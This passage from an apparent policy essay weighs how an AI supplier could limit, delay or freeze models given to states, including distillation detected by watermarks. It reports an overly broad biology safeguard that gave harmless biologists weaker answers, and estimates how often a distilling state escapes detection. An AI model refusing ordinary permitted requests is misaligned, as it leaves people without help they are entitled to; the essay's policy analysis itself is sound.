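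Another option is to limit only the capability the state has agreed to give up. If it has agreed not to develop hacking tools, the supplier could send hacking requests to an older model and let the newest one answer everything else. For biology, Anthropic chose a limit like this over a delay. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched the model with a very broad classifier and refined it afterwards, because holding the model back to improve its safeguards first would have delayed access by "weeks or months". In the meantime, biologists with harmless questions got weaker answers.

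Limits on skills are less useful if the forgone capability is broad, such as general research ability, because too many ordinary requests would need the older model. People also object that such limits are unfair. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, criticises Anthropic for limiting help with building AI, and compares this to Microsoft forbidding people to write competing applications on Windows. A state that had promised not to build such models would have a weaker complaint, but its universities might still want to teach the subject.

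Safeguards against extraction do not leave honest customers with an older model. They may also have helped delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5, though only one anonymous source in The Business Times blamed them.

The supplier could also lengthen the lag only for a state proven to have distilled, most simply by no longer upgrading that state's model. The state's public services would keep running, unlike after a cut-off, and its supply lag would grow by a month every month. In the example, the student is 12.2 months behind when finished. If the supplier froze upgrades that day, and the recipient had no newer teacher and no way to improve the student itself, the domestic lag would reach 18 months within six months. If a state is caught quickly, giving every recipient older models would therefore gain the supplier less than half a year.

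The longer lag for everyone has a clearer advantage against states that escape detection. If each new student model had an independent 45% chance of being caught, the lower rate in the watermark experiments, three in a row would all escape detection about 17% of the time. But a freeze based on a watermark test would rarely affect an honest state.

Open-weight models weaken this penalty. A freeze can take away at most the supplied model's lead over the best model the recipient can download and run. With a supply lag of six months and a floor of four, the supplied model has no such lead in general ability. The threat would work better with a supply lag of two or three months, or with a supplied model that is much better than open ones at something the state needs, such as its own language. This suggests starting with a shorter lag than a supplier worried about distillation would naturally choose.

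The recipient would need protection against a supplier that lengthened the lag for unrelated reasons. Leicht warns that the United States tends to combine its sources of leverage, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. An independent body should therefore decide whether a breach has occurred and how long the freeze lasts. Leicht also suggests that other countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed frontier access. If a company broke its guarantee, the state could cut off the power and make the company's expensive data centre unusable.
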